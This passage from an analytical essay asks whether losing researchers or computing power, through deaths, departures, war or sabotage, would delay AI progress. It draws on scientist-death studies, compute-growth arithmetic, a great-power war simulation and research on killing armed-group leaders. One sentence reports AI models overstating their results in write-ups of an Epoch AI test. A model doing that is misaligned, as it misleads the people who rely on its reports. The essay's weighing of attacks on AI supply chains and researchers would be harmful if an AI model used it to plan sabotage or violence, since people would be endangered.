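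Azoulay and colleagues think the decline came from losing ideas that nobody else could supply, because it was larger among co-authors who worked on topics close to the dead scientist's own. Co-authors of scientists with good connections to the main funding agency did no worse than the rest, which suggests that the loss of a powerful friend was not the cause.

Inventors in companies show a similar effect. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Jaravel, Petkova and Bell linked American patents to tax records and compared the co-inventors of 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger with the co-inventors of similar inventors who were still alive. Eight years after the death, the co-inventors who had lost a partner earned 4% less and produced 15% fewer patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Much of the value of a partnership had come from years of working together,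 and the surviving partner could not easily rebuild it with somebody new.

These studies follow individuals, so they cannot show whether others took up the work. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked at whole subfields, narrow topics that a computer identified from the wording and keywords of papers. It compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose leading figure lived. Former collaborators of the dead scientists published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6% more.

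Collaborators had written only about 11% of the subfield's papers, so the decline in their work removed roughly 2% of its output, while the smaller percentage increase from everyone else added more than 7%. The direct estimate for the whole subfield is a rise of 5.2%, though it is too imprecise to rule out no change. Both effects grew with time, and by the fifth year the extra papers fully made up for the missing ones.

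Most of the extra papers came from outsiders who had done little in the subfield before, rather than from the dead scientist's established rivals. These papers dealt with mainstream questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and an unusually large number became highly cited. Few of the eminent scientists had been in a position to block these outsiders' grants or papers. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 had sat on the agency's funding panels and another three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to compete with such a prominent figure.

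### Scientists whom the Nazis dismissed

In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from German universities. Within about a year, physics, chemistry and mathematics had each lost roughly 13 to 18% of their scientists. The economist Fabian Waldinger has used the uneven losses between departments as a natural experiment in several papers. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), he compared scientists who remained in departments that had lost colleagues with scientists in departments that had lost none. Those who lost colleagues did not become less productive, even when the colleagues were eminent.

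In a 2016 paper, Waldinger found that departments as a whole did suffer. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's research output by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much departments usually differ), and the shortfall lasted for decades. Departments lost the dismissed scientists' own work and did not manage to hire people as good. In a 2010 paper, he also found that doctoral students in mathematics had less successful careers if their department had lost good professors.

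The American studies followed people who had written papers or patents together, which most colleagues in a department do not do, so their findings can differ from Waldinger's result for individuals without contradicting it. *Superstar Extinction* also found that the size of a co-author's loss depended more on sharing the dead scientist's topics than on working nearby.

Many of the dismissed scientists carried on working abroad. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Moser, Voena and Waldinger compared the branches of chemistry of émigrés to the United States with those of other German chemists. Patents by American inventors rose by 31% more in the émigrés' branches. Most of the increase came from inventors new to those branches, while those already active in them did not become more productive. So chemistry worldwide lost much less than German departments did.

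In each of these settings, the people or institutions closest to the missing scientist suffered the lasting losses, and newcomers or other countries made up for at least part of those losses. This supports the first premise of the futility argument, that others can do the work.

### What the studies cannot show about pace

The futility argument also includes a claim about speed, for which the evidence is much weaker. All these studies compare affected researchers with unaffected ones. If losing a scientist slowed both groups equally, for example because nobody made a discovery that all of biology would have used, the comparison would not detect the slowdown.

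Azoulay and colleagues found that the newcomers in the 2019 study did not publish more in total. The papers they added to the eminent scientist's subfield replaced papers they would have written in another, so the subfield recovered partly at the expense of its neighbours. The counts also exclude every paper on which the eminent scientist was an author. This keeps the comparison clean, but it means the counts don't account for the work the scientist would have gone on to do. Azoulay and colleagues regard their results as evidence about the direction of science more than about its rate of progress.

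A five-year delay is short in biology, but it is far longer than the weeks or months that separate the leading AI developers. AI companies might well make up for a lost researcher's work faster than outsiders made up for missing papers in biology, because they can hire within weeks and already have large teams on similar problems, but none of the studies measures how long they would take.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields that are organised differently. Biologists mostly work in small, nearly independent groups, whereas frontier AI depends on a few large organisations with very expensive equipment. The closest comparison in their data is with subfields that rely on large clinical trials, which make up about a tenth of the total. The effects there were similar in size, but there were too few of these subfields for a firm conclusion.

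The effect of fear is also missing from this evidence. The American scientists died mostly of illness and accidents, so their colleagues had no reason to fear being next, unlike the colleagues of murdered nuclear scientists. The German dismissals did frighten people, but those who left could continue their work in a country that welcomed them.

### Departures from AI companies

AI companies have often lost leaders and senior researchers, and anyone can check from public release dates whether the work continued. At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left with several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic the following year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day Anthropic introduced its first Claude model. The split did not visibly hold OpenAI back, and it created another frontier developer.

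OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. The board appointed the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive and replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board.

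ChatGPT kept running throughout. OpenAI postponed a shop for customised versions of it from November to January, telling developers that unexpected events had kept it busy. The company showed its video model Sora in February 2024 and released a new flagship model, GPT-4o, in May. Altman was gone for only five days, too short a time to show much about how research would have gone without him. The employees' threat is more informative, because if they had carried it out, they would have continued much the same work at Microsoft. Yudkowsky predicts that Google's researchers would likewise continue their work elsewhere if Google closed its laboratories.

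The departures of 2024 were permanent. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, left OpenAI in May. Another co-founder, John Schulman, moved to Anthropic in August, and Murati and the chief research officer, Bob McGrew, announced their departures on 25 September. OpenAI released the full version of o1 in December and showed its successor, o3, later that month. But The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-5 was behind schedule, mainly because of disappointing training runs and a shortage of good data, though it also mentioned turmoil among the staff. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and nobody outside the company can say how much sooner it would have come if everyone had stayed.

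Other companies have had mixed results. Half of the twelve founders of xAI, the predecessor of SpaceXAI, had left by February 2026, yet SpaceXAI ranked fourth among all laboratories that September. Meta's Llama 4 models, by contrast, disappointed in April 2025, and Business Insider found the next month that only three of the fourteen people who wrote the first Llama paper still worked at Meta. The departures may have contributed to the disappointing results, but Meta's choices about how to build the models may have mattered more.

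Meta's later recruitment from its rivals shows that companies do not regard senior researchers as interchangeable. Some of its offers were reportedly worth more than $100 million. But the amount a company will pay depends on how much it expects to gain over its competitors. A three-month lead can be worth billions to one firm and hardly change when the technology arrives.

Nearly all the people in these cases kept working in AI, so their departures show only that most of the firms could continue without them. The deaths of scientists and inventors are still better evidence of what happens when a field loses a person's skill altogether.

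### Do AI systems make researchers easier to replace?

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. In principle, this should make individual researchers easier to replace, because a company can run as many copies of a model as it has chips for and does not lose them when staff retire or move to a competitor.

In their own reports, the laboratories have been more cautious about whole jobs than about individual tasks. In February 2026 Anthropic published a survey of 16 of its technical staff when it released Claude Opus 4.6. Their median estimate was that the model had doubled their productivity, but none thought it could replace even a junior researcher within three months. Models have improved greatly since then, so the survey is a poor guide to the end of the year.

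A more recent test, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, comes closer to the question. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent one.

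A substitute for a leading researcher would have to find new methods, which these models could not yet do reliably. The models may still help a human substitute make the next discovery sooner, because a researcher with a hundred capable assistants can try many more ideas.

Suppose that a project takes ten months, two for people to choose the experiments and interpret them and eight for programming and testing. If AI cuts the eight months to one, the project takes three. If an experienced researcher then leaves and the replacement needs four months for the human part instead of two, the project is delayed by two months, the same as it would be without AI. But the delay makes the project 67% longer with AI, compared with 20% without it. The loss also sets the firm back further against its rivals when they all have AI, since a rival with the same tools could finish two-thirds of a comparable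 project in those two months. The rivals' speed also means that the field as a whole loses less, provided that they have systems about as good and enough computing power to run them.

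## How much time would lost computing power cost?

Researchers who take over a lost colleague's work need computing power, and broken chips can't be replaced by downloading a copy. How long losing chips would delay AI depends mainly on how fast the world adds new ones.

### How much compute there is and who has it

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, a chip that can perform 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The comparison uses the chips' specifications, and real performance can differ. Chip companies also rarely disclose exact sales, so most of Epoch AI's estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

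By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The equivalent of about 16 million was probably running, since new chips take weeks or months to install. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total sold would reach the equivalent of about 50 million H100s by the end of 2026.

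Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about a quarter of the world total and Chinese companies just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A later Epoch AI estimate, which uses customs records to trace where chips end up, finds that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Smuggling could explain much of the difference between the two Chinese figures. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world total, though the true number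 could be less than half or more than double that.

Companies that own compute rent much of it to others, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The total is 6.1 million, less than 40% of the compute then running. The rest went to uses such as smaller AI developers' work, open-weight models and social media recommendation systems.

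### From a lost share to a delay

Suppose that the world's compute doubles every T months and that a share f of it disappears overnight. The world then has only as much compute as it had some months earlier, and that number of months is the immediate setback:

setback = T × log₂(1 / (1 − f))

The logarithm counts lost doublings. Losing half of all compute undoes one doubling, so it costs T months, and losing three-quarters undoes two.

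If new supply arrives as planned, the loss becomes a smaller and smaller part of a growing total. After t months the planned total is 2^(t/T) times its original size, so the missing share has fallen from f to f × 2^(−t/T). The setback is then

setback after t months = T × log₂(1 / (1 − f × 2^(−t/T)))

which shrinks towards zero. Nobody has to replace the lost chips for this to happen.

The delay depends on T, the time total computing power takes to double. Epoch AI found in early 2026 that the total had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which puts T at seven months. At that rate, losing 1% causes a delay of about three days. Losing 10% causes a delay of 1.1 months at first, which shrinks to 0.5 months after one doubling.

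Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months. This measures new sales rather than the total, but when sales grow at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at the same rate. The 2.6-fold growth in capacity gives almost the same doubling time, 8.7 months. With T at nine months, the setbacks are about a third longer:

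| Share of compute lost | Setback at first | After 9 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 days | 2 days | 1 day |
| 10% | 1.4 months | 0.7 months | 0.3 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 3.7 months | 1.7 months |
| 90% | 30 months | 7.8 months | 3.3 months |

For a sense of scale, 10% of the running compute is roughly what OpenAI used for everything it did at the end of 2025.

A given loss of compute causes a longer delay when compute is growing more slowly. In 2023 the compute sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that pace a 10% loss would have caused a three-week delay. If growth fell to 50% a year, the delay would be three months. Epoch AI sees hints of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. A slowdown within a few years is still plausible, because spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching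 $1 trillion a year and Epoch AI doubts that it can keep rising so fast unless AI greatly speeds up the whole economy.

These calculations assume steady doubling, interchangeable chips, new supply that arrives on time, and AI progress that keeps pace with total compute. AI chip production became a binding constraint in 2026 and new manufacturing capacity takes years to build, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Manufacturers therefore could not quickly make extra chips to replace lost ones. The formula requires only the chips already planned, but it fails if those are late or have no working data centre to go to.

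### Why progress does not keep step with compute

Extra compute brings diminishing returns. Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its capability scale since late 2024. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so developers have been multiplying compute to get roughly equal steps in capability. At 14 points a year, the 1.4-month setback from a 10% loss of compute amounts to 1.6 points, which is well within the margin of error for a single model and would be hard to see in published scores.

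The second formula is too optimistic in one respect, though. It measures chips, and research that nobody did while chips were short stays undone after the shortage ends. One way to allow for this is to add up the lost research time. Suppose that the speed of research, compared with its planned speed, varies with the square root of the compute available, compared with the planned compute. After a 10% loss, research would run 5% slower at first and gradually return to full speed. For small losses, the total time lost is about

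0.5 × f × T / 0.69

or 20 days for a 10% loss with T at nine months. If speed were proportional to compute, the factor of 0.5 would disappear and the loss would come to about 1.3 months. A 90% loss would cost about seven months under the square root and about a year if speed were proportional. Nobody has measured the right relationship well, but the delay under either assumption is permanent, whereas the shortfall in chips fades.

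Better algorithms reduce the delay because they get more out of each chip. If new methods doubled the results from a given amount of compute every nine months, and compute itself also doubled every nine months, the combined effect would double every 4.5 months. The immediate setback from a 10% loss of compute would then be 0.7 months instead of 1.4. The actual reduction would be smaller, because researchers need compute to find better methods. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than the final training of its models.

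Developers can also reallocate the chips that survive. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving its users, so it could have protected its research for a time by limiting free use or raising prices, though it would have lost revenue and perhaps customers. Developers can also rent compute from others. If the five leading developers had together lost 10% of all the compute running at the end of 2025, they would have lost about a quarter of what they used. They could have replaced it by renting about a sixth of everyone else's.

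Such transfers happen even between competitors, but they are expensive. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent about 300,000 H100-equivalents and some further capacity from xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, for up to $15 billion a year. Hourly prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and CNAS warns that rising costs could price out researchers and scientists. In a shortage, the richest developers would probably keep most of their compute and other users would bear much of the loss.

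This reserve may not last. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world total triples. Their share would reach about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Frontier developers that already used most of the world's chips would have few others to use after a large loss, so the delay would be closer to the one the formulas give.

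### A model of war between great powers

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?* (2026), a study of war between great powers, simulates these effects together. It estimates how much later the United States or China would reach superhuman AI if the other destroyed much of its computing power.

The simulation needs three main inputs. The first is the amount of effective compute at which AI is assumed to reach a given level. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that run on it. The second input is a forecast of each country's physical compute. The third is a model of how compute leads to better methods, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The simulation calculates the delay by comparing the date when a country would reach the required amount with the date when it would do so after losing some of its compute.

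Even a one-time loss of more than 90% of a country's compute has little effect on that date. The table of setbacks suggests why. A 90% loss initially sets the stock of chips back two and a half years, but the gap shrinks to about three months after a year and a half, because most of the chips the country will use had not yet been made when the loss occurred.

That result assumes that the country keeps building at the planned pace, so the simulation doesn't test the fourth premise of the futility argument, that others will carry on. Investors and insurers might well refuse to pay for new data centres in wartime, as the study acknowledges, and the government would then have to pay for them itself.

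A government could also pool the surviving compute. In the simulation, it can give nine-tenths of it to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses everything for research. If the company had been using a fifth of the country's compute and the country lost half of its total, nine-tenths of the remaining half would be 45% of the original total, more than twice what the company had before. In the simulation, pooling cancels much of the delay and in some cases leaves the leading company better off than if nothing had happened. The real benefit would probably be smaller, since a government would need time to take over the chips, and software written for one company's chips often needs changes to run well on another's.

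Across all the wars it considers, the study suggests a delay of roughly one to five years. This is much longer than the delay from a one-time loss of compute because the range includes wars so extensive that new compute doesn't arrive as planned either. A government determined to continue would still reach its goal eventually.

The estimate that the United States and China might delay each other by one to five years is rough, and it depends on several forecasts. For China, the study starts from an estimate of 14% of the world's compute and assumes that the share will fall to 9% as the United States closes off imports, smuggling and rented access. It also assumes that AI will speed up its own development, so that methods improve very fast in the last years before superintelligence. If that acceleration is weaker than expected, better methods will make up for less of the lost compute and the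 delay could be longer. The simulation considers only the loss of compute, although a war between the two countries would also affect researchers and the rest of the economy.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The study responds to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that states can disable each other's AI projects and will do so if a rival comes close to superintelligence. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers will not attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

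They argue that superintelligence would give the first country to build it overwhelming military power. A rival that believed this would prefer the risks of sabotage to being dominated. Large AI projects need so much compute in one place that a state can neither hide them nor fully protect them. Each government therefore knows that the other could stop its project, so both have a reason to hold back or negotiate.

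Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the country under attack can usually see it coming and tell who launched it. AI improves in many small steps, none of which obviously calls for a response, and outsiders may be unable to judge how dangerous a rival's project has become. A government might also conceal its project, or not believe that superintelligence would be decisive.

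They also question whether sabotage would work. A state could rebuild its data centres, move the training elsewhere or spread it over several places. A threat of sabotage may not be believable either, since the other side could answer with war. The United States said in 2018 that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Chinese leaders might reasonably prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

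A commenter under the article, apparently one of the three people who made the proposal, suggested a clearer line for states to draw. They could refuse to tolerate a rival setting thousands of AI systems to do fully automated AI research. Such an effort would probably take months, giving other states time to notice and disrupt it. Governments could refine the line over time through talks. Another commenter agreed that nuclear deterrence is more stable but thought Wildeford and Delaney had overstated the difficulties. If projects became harder to disrupt, states that valued the stand-off could agree to keep their compute concentrated and open to inspection.

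The replies are stronger on when a state would act than on how much time it would gain. A state may be able to notice a project and interrupt it, but that doesn't mean the project would stay stopped. The simulation gives Wildeford and Delaney some support on that point, because even a very damaging war only delays a determined government. Deterrence could still work, since a government may give way to avoid a war whether or not the war would end its AI project.

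A state wants its rival to fall behind, whereas a private opponent who wants to stop AI needs every developer to slow down. If American developers lost two years in a war and Chinese developers lost nothing, China would gain two years on its rival. But the world's best AI would be delayed by only seven months, China's average lag, if Chinese developers could keep up their pace alone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could therefore be right about what states can do to each other, and the futility argument could still be largely right about AI as a whole.

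### When the supply of new chips is the weak point

A shortfall in compute shrinks only if new chips keep arriving, and redundancy is weakest in chip production. Organisations all over the world use AI chips, but very few firms can make the most advanced ones, as Epoch AI explains. Other firms would need years to learn the work and build the capacity. The second premise, that others have the means to carry on, is therefore much better supported for using chips than for making them.

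If no new chips arrive for three months, compute falls three months behind schedule. With a doubling time T of nine months, that leaves about 21% less compute than planned. If production then returns to its original schedule, the delay shrinks to 1.4 months over the next nine months. If production resumes only at the level where it stopped, compute stays three months behind. An interruption lasting years could set compute back by years.

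The chips in use would keep running in the meantime. Epoch AI notes that companies can research and train new models on a fixed amount of compute, so an interruption would slow progress without stopping it. AI companies could also outbid other buyers for the remaining production. In 2025 their demand was already pushing up prices for makers of phones, cars and games consoles.

Since October 2022 the United States has limited the sale of advanced AI chips to China. China has ended up with about a tenth of the world's compute, but its models have stayed only months behind American ones. This evidence is imperfect because the controls had gaps, smuggling may account for a third of China's compute, and Chinese developers could learn from American models. It does suggest that a partial restriction causes less delay than the difference in chips would imply.

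Production is concentrated enough that a great power at war could probably delay frontier AI by years, so the claim that sabotage can never slow AI is too strong. The same concentration would make it easier for governments to enforce an international ban of the kind Yudkowsky wants, because inspectors would have only a few manufacturers to watch.

The long delays come from losses that continue for months or years while the other side tries to rebuild. A state at war may be able to keep inflicting such losses, but a private person doesn't have a state's means. A private attacker would also face governments that treat chips as strategic technology and an industry that spends close to $1 trillion a year on expansion, and either could start repairs as soon as the attack was over. A short interruption of all production would cause a delay about as long as the interruption, and damage to a small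 part of production would cause a shorter one. Losing 1% of the world's compute would set the total back by only four days, even though by the end of 2026 that would mean losing about half a million H100-equivalents, worth billions of dollars.

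## What does research on killing the leaders of armed groups show?

Studies of armed groups are the largest body of evidence on whether organisations survive the killing or capture of a leader, known as leadership decapitation. States have removed the leaders of such groups hundreds of times since 1945, and press reports and databases document what the groups did afterwards. Companies rarely lose a leader to violence, so no comparable record exists for them.

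The studies are relevant to two premises of the futility argument, that others can do the work and that they will carry on. If a hunted group that works in secret can replace its leader, that would suggest a company with a board of directors can too, but only if armed groups usually survive the loss and companies resemble them in the ways that matter.

### The main studies

The best-known sceptical study is *When Heads Roll* (2009), by the political scientist Jenna Jordan. She examined 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which a state targeted a terrorist group's leader or a senior deputy, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. She counted a case as a success only if the group then stayed inactive for two years, and 17% of the cases passed this test. Among groups that had never lost a leader, 70% collapsed, a higher share than among groups that had lost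 one, The Wilson Quarterly reported in 2010. Jordan concluded that removing leaders does not work and may even prolong a group's life.

Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), came to nearly the opposite conclusion by studying how long groups last. He examined 207 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2008, of which 131 lost a top leader at least once. He used a survival model, a method that medical researchers use to compare how long patients live with and without a treatment. It estimates a hazard rate, which is roughly the chance that a surviving group will end in the coming year. Groups that had lost a leader had a hazard rate 3.6 to 6.7 times as high as other groups, depending on whether he assumed that the effect of a loss lasted one year, two years or indefinitely.

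Even so, only 40 of the 131 groups, or 30%, ended within two years of losing a leader. Price estimates that groups lasted 16 years on average. If they ended at a steady rate, about 12% would end in any two-year period. Losing a leader therefore seems to make a group much more likely to end, but most groups still survive for at least two years.

In *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), Johnston identified 118 attempts to remove the top insurgent leader in 90 campaigns between governments and insurgents. Of these attempts, 46 succeeded. A success raised the chance that the campaign would end in the following year by roughly 25%, according to his Belfer Center summary, *The Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Combating Insurgencies*. Governments were almost 33% more likely to win in years when they removed a leader than in years when they tried and failed. Insurgents who had lost their leader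 also carried out fewer attacks and killed fewer people. But Johnston writes that removing leaders is not a sure solution and helps most as part of a larger campaign.

| | Jordan (2009) | Price | Johnston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 298 operations against leaders or deputies | 207 groups, 131 of which lost a top leader | 118 attempts on top leaders, 46 successful |
| Comparison | Groups that kept their leaders | Groups that had not lost a leader | Failed attempts |
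| Outcome | Two years of inactivity | How long the group lasts | End of the war, government victory, violence |
| Older groups | More resilient | More resilient | Possibly less resilient |
| Religious groups | More resilient | Less resilient after a loss | No clear difference |

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Jordan's 17% is a share of cases rather than of groups, so a group that survives can be counted several times as it loses more leaders. Suppose that nine groups each collapse after losing one leader and a tenth group survives 41 losses. Then 90% of the groups collapse, but only 9 of the 50 losses, or 18%, end a group.

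Real data are lopsided in this way. Jordan's later book, *Leadership Decapitation* (2019), covers more than 1,000 cases and 180 groups, but the political scientist Megan Stewart points out that most cases concern nine groups. Her review appears in *No Silver Bullets*, a set of reviews of the book with an introduction by Tankel.

Studies also disagree on whether groups that lose a leader are more likely to collapse than groups that keep theirs. In Price's data, 71% of the groups that lost a leader had ended by 2008, against 58% of the rest, whereas Jordan found that groups that kept their leaders collapsed more often. Differences in which groups they studied may explain the disagreement. Price left out nearly all groups that had carried out fewer than four attacks or killed nobody, because many tiny groups vanish after an attack or two. Such groups often end before any state goes after their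 leaders, so including many of them would make losing a leader seem to have no effect on a group's survival, or even to improve it.

The gap between 71% and 58% is also much smaller than Price's hazard rates suggest. A group that lasts 30 years has far more time to lose a leader than one that lasts two, so a simple comparison puts many long-lived groups among those that lost leaders. The survival model largely corrects for this by comparing groups year by year.

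Jordan (2012) reviews both 2012 studies in *Article Review 15* and asks what happened to the 70% of groups that outlived the loss of their leader by more than two years. She argues that if a group ends ten years after losing its leader, something else may well have ended it. Price thinks a two-year limit is too strict, and compares it to judging cancer treatment by its painful short-term side effects.

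States choose which leaders to target and when, which can also bias the results of all these studies. Johnston notes that governments often act when a war has reached a stalemate or when a group is especially strong. If states mostly remove the leaders of strong groups, decapitation will look less effective than it is, and if they mostly catch the leaders of groups that are already falling apart, it will look more effective than it is.

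In one check on this, Price looked at groups whose leaders had died of illness or in accidents, since no state had chosen those groups as targets. These groups were 2.5 times as likely to end as groups that had not lost a leader this way. There were few such deaths, and the result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but it suggests that states' choice of targets doesn't explain the whole effect.

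### Failed attempts as a control

Johnston's solution was to compare successful attempts with failed ones. A government's decision to try to remove a leader depends on how the war is going, but luck plays a part in whether a serious attempt succeeds. His 2010 working paper, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Counterinsurgency Campaigns*, describes a Chechen leader who survived because his travel plans changed at short notice. If luck decides the outcome, the groups whose leaders survived show roughly what would have happened to the other groups if their leaders had survived too.

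The comparison works only if the failed attempts nearly succeeded. Johnston therefore excluded rumoured plots. He also excluded cases in which the leader had left long before the operation began, because a leader who receives a warning may run a better organisation. He then checked whether the successes and failures had differed beforehand in the type of government, the country's wealth and population, and the terrain and location of the fighting, and found a clear difference only in population.

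Jordan calls the study rigorous but objects that a failed attempt is not the same as no attempt. A failed attempt may kill bystanders and so bring the group recruits, or it may teach the group to organise better. Suppose 10% of insurgencies end in a given year if nobody goes after the leader, 10% end after a successful attempt and 8% end after a failed one. Comparing successful attempts with failed ones would then suggest that success raises the chance of an ending by 25%, although removing the leader achieved nothing compared with leaving him alone.

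Johnston tested for this and found that changes in violence were linked to successful attempts, not failed ones. Jordan replies that failed attempts could still have effects he did not measure, and that he needs to compare his cases with groups that have not lost a leader. She also notes that his data stop in 2003, before many of the removals that groups survived.

### What helps a group survive?

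Price argues that losing a leader can destroy a group only if the leader matters a great deal and is hard to replace. Jordan's book identifies three things that help a group survive the loss. A bureaucracy gives it a chain of command, so members know who takes over. Popular support brings in new members and money. If the surrounding community already shares the group's ideology, the group does not need a particular leader to explain it.

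Groups that lacked these things have sometimes collapsed. The leader of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo put together its complicated mixture of beliefs himself, and the sect lost more than 90% of its members in the 1990s, the decade of his arrest. In Peru, Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path insurgents, was so afraid of a coup that he trained nobody to succeed him, according to a study Price quotes. His capture in 1992 crippled the group's attempt to take power.

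Age seems to help because older groups have had time to establish routines. In the version of Price's model that allows for age, losing a leader multiplies a group's risk of ending by about

e^(2.17 − 0.073 × age in years)

That is a factor of almost nine for a new group, about four after ten years and two after twenty. Price says that the effect may disappear at around twenty years. His central estimate at that age is still a doubling, so he must say this because the estimate is uncertain. Jordan also finds that decapitation has much less effect on groups more than twenty years old.

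Johnston found that removing a leader may have more effect in longer wars, and suggests that it breaks the morale of tired fighters. Jordan doubts this because Johnston only separated groups older than ten years from younger ones, and so may have missed the resilience of much older groups.

The evidence on size and religion is weaker. Jordan finds that larger groups survive better, which is what we would expect if they have more bureaucracy, but Price finds no difference between small and large groups. Jordan also finds that religious groups are the most resilient, which she attributes to support from their communities. In Price's data, religious groups generally lasted longer than nationalist ones but were almost five times as likely to end after losing a leader. He thinks this is because their leaders interpret the faith for everyone else. Since the two studies disagree even about the direction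 of religion's effect, neither is a safe basis for predictions about other kinds of organisation.

Stewart adds that being hunted may make armed groups more resilient. States have targeted Islamist and separatist groups most often, so these groups have had the most reason to protect their leaders and plan for succession, and this experience may explain their resilience better than their ideology does.

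### Succession in the Islamic State

The organisation now known as the Islamic State shows how a group can learn to replace its leaders. It began as al-Qaeda in Iraq under Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a foreigner whom many Iraqis disliked. After American forces killed him in June 2006, the group chose Abu Umar al-Baghdadi, a little-known Iraqi administrator, as its leader and turned a loose alliance of militant groups into a structured organisation.

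It also set out what a leader needed, including religious credentials, a record of service and a claim to descent from the Prophet Muhammad's tribe. These rules attached authority to the office, so a successor did not need a following of his own. Abu Umar's successor, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, was also little known when he took over. After his death in 2019, the group appointed a man whose real name it did not reveal, and no branch abroad withdrew its allegiance.

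Craig Whiteside, a specialist on the group, also reviewed Jordan's book for Tankel's collection. He calls Zarqawi's death the clearest example he knows of decapitation backfiring, and criticises Jordan for overlooking these details and relying on poor data. Her source, the Global Terrorism Database, attributes 68 attacks to the group in 2005, only five in 2006 and 41 in 2007. Whiteside has collected 1,104 statements that the group issued in 2006 and 932 from 2007, and more than 90% of them claim at least one attack. The true numbers of attacks were therefore probably in the thousands.

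Zarqawi's group was growing stronger in the year when he died, and the US military was close to giving up an Iraqi province to it. Yet Jordan's figures show the group's attacks falling by more than 90% that year, which would suggest that decapitation had worked very well. Whiteside agrees with Jordan's general conclusion and thinks better data would have supported it. But any study that measures a group's strength by counting its attacks may have the same problem, including Johnston's, which takes its figures on violence from the same database.

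Al-Qaeda itself had another kind of redundancy, in its middle managers. States targeted leaders of al-Qaeda and its affiliates 288 times between 1995 and 2016, by Jordan's count, without defeating any of the groups. Colin Clarke, another of the reviewers, explains that middle managers linked the leadership to the local branches and could carry out its strategy as they saw fit, so Osama bin Laden's death in 2011 had little effect on branches in west Africa. Losing him may still have changed the organisation. His successor struggled to inspire the same loyalty, and Clarke wonders whether bin Laden could have prevented the split that produced the Islamic State.

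### Leaders killed in the Middle East since 2024

In autumn 2024 Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of the Lebanese group Hezbollah, and Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas, within weeks of each other. After Nasrallah's death, the Arab Center for Research and Policy Studies judged that his loss was unlikely to seriously damage Hezbollah's longer-term capabilities. Jordan's theory also predicts this, because Hezbollah was more than forty years old and had a large bureaucracy and deep popular support.

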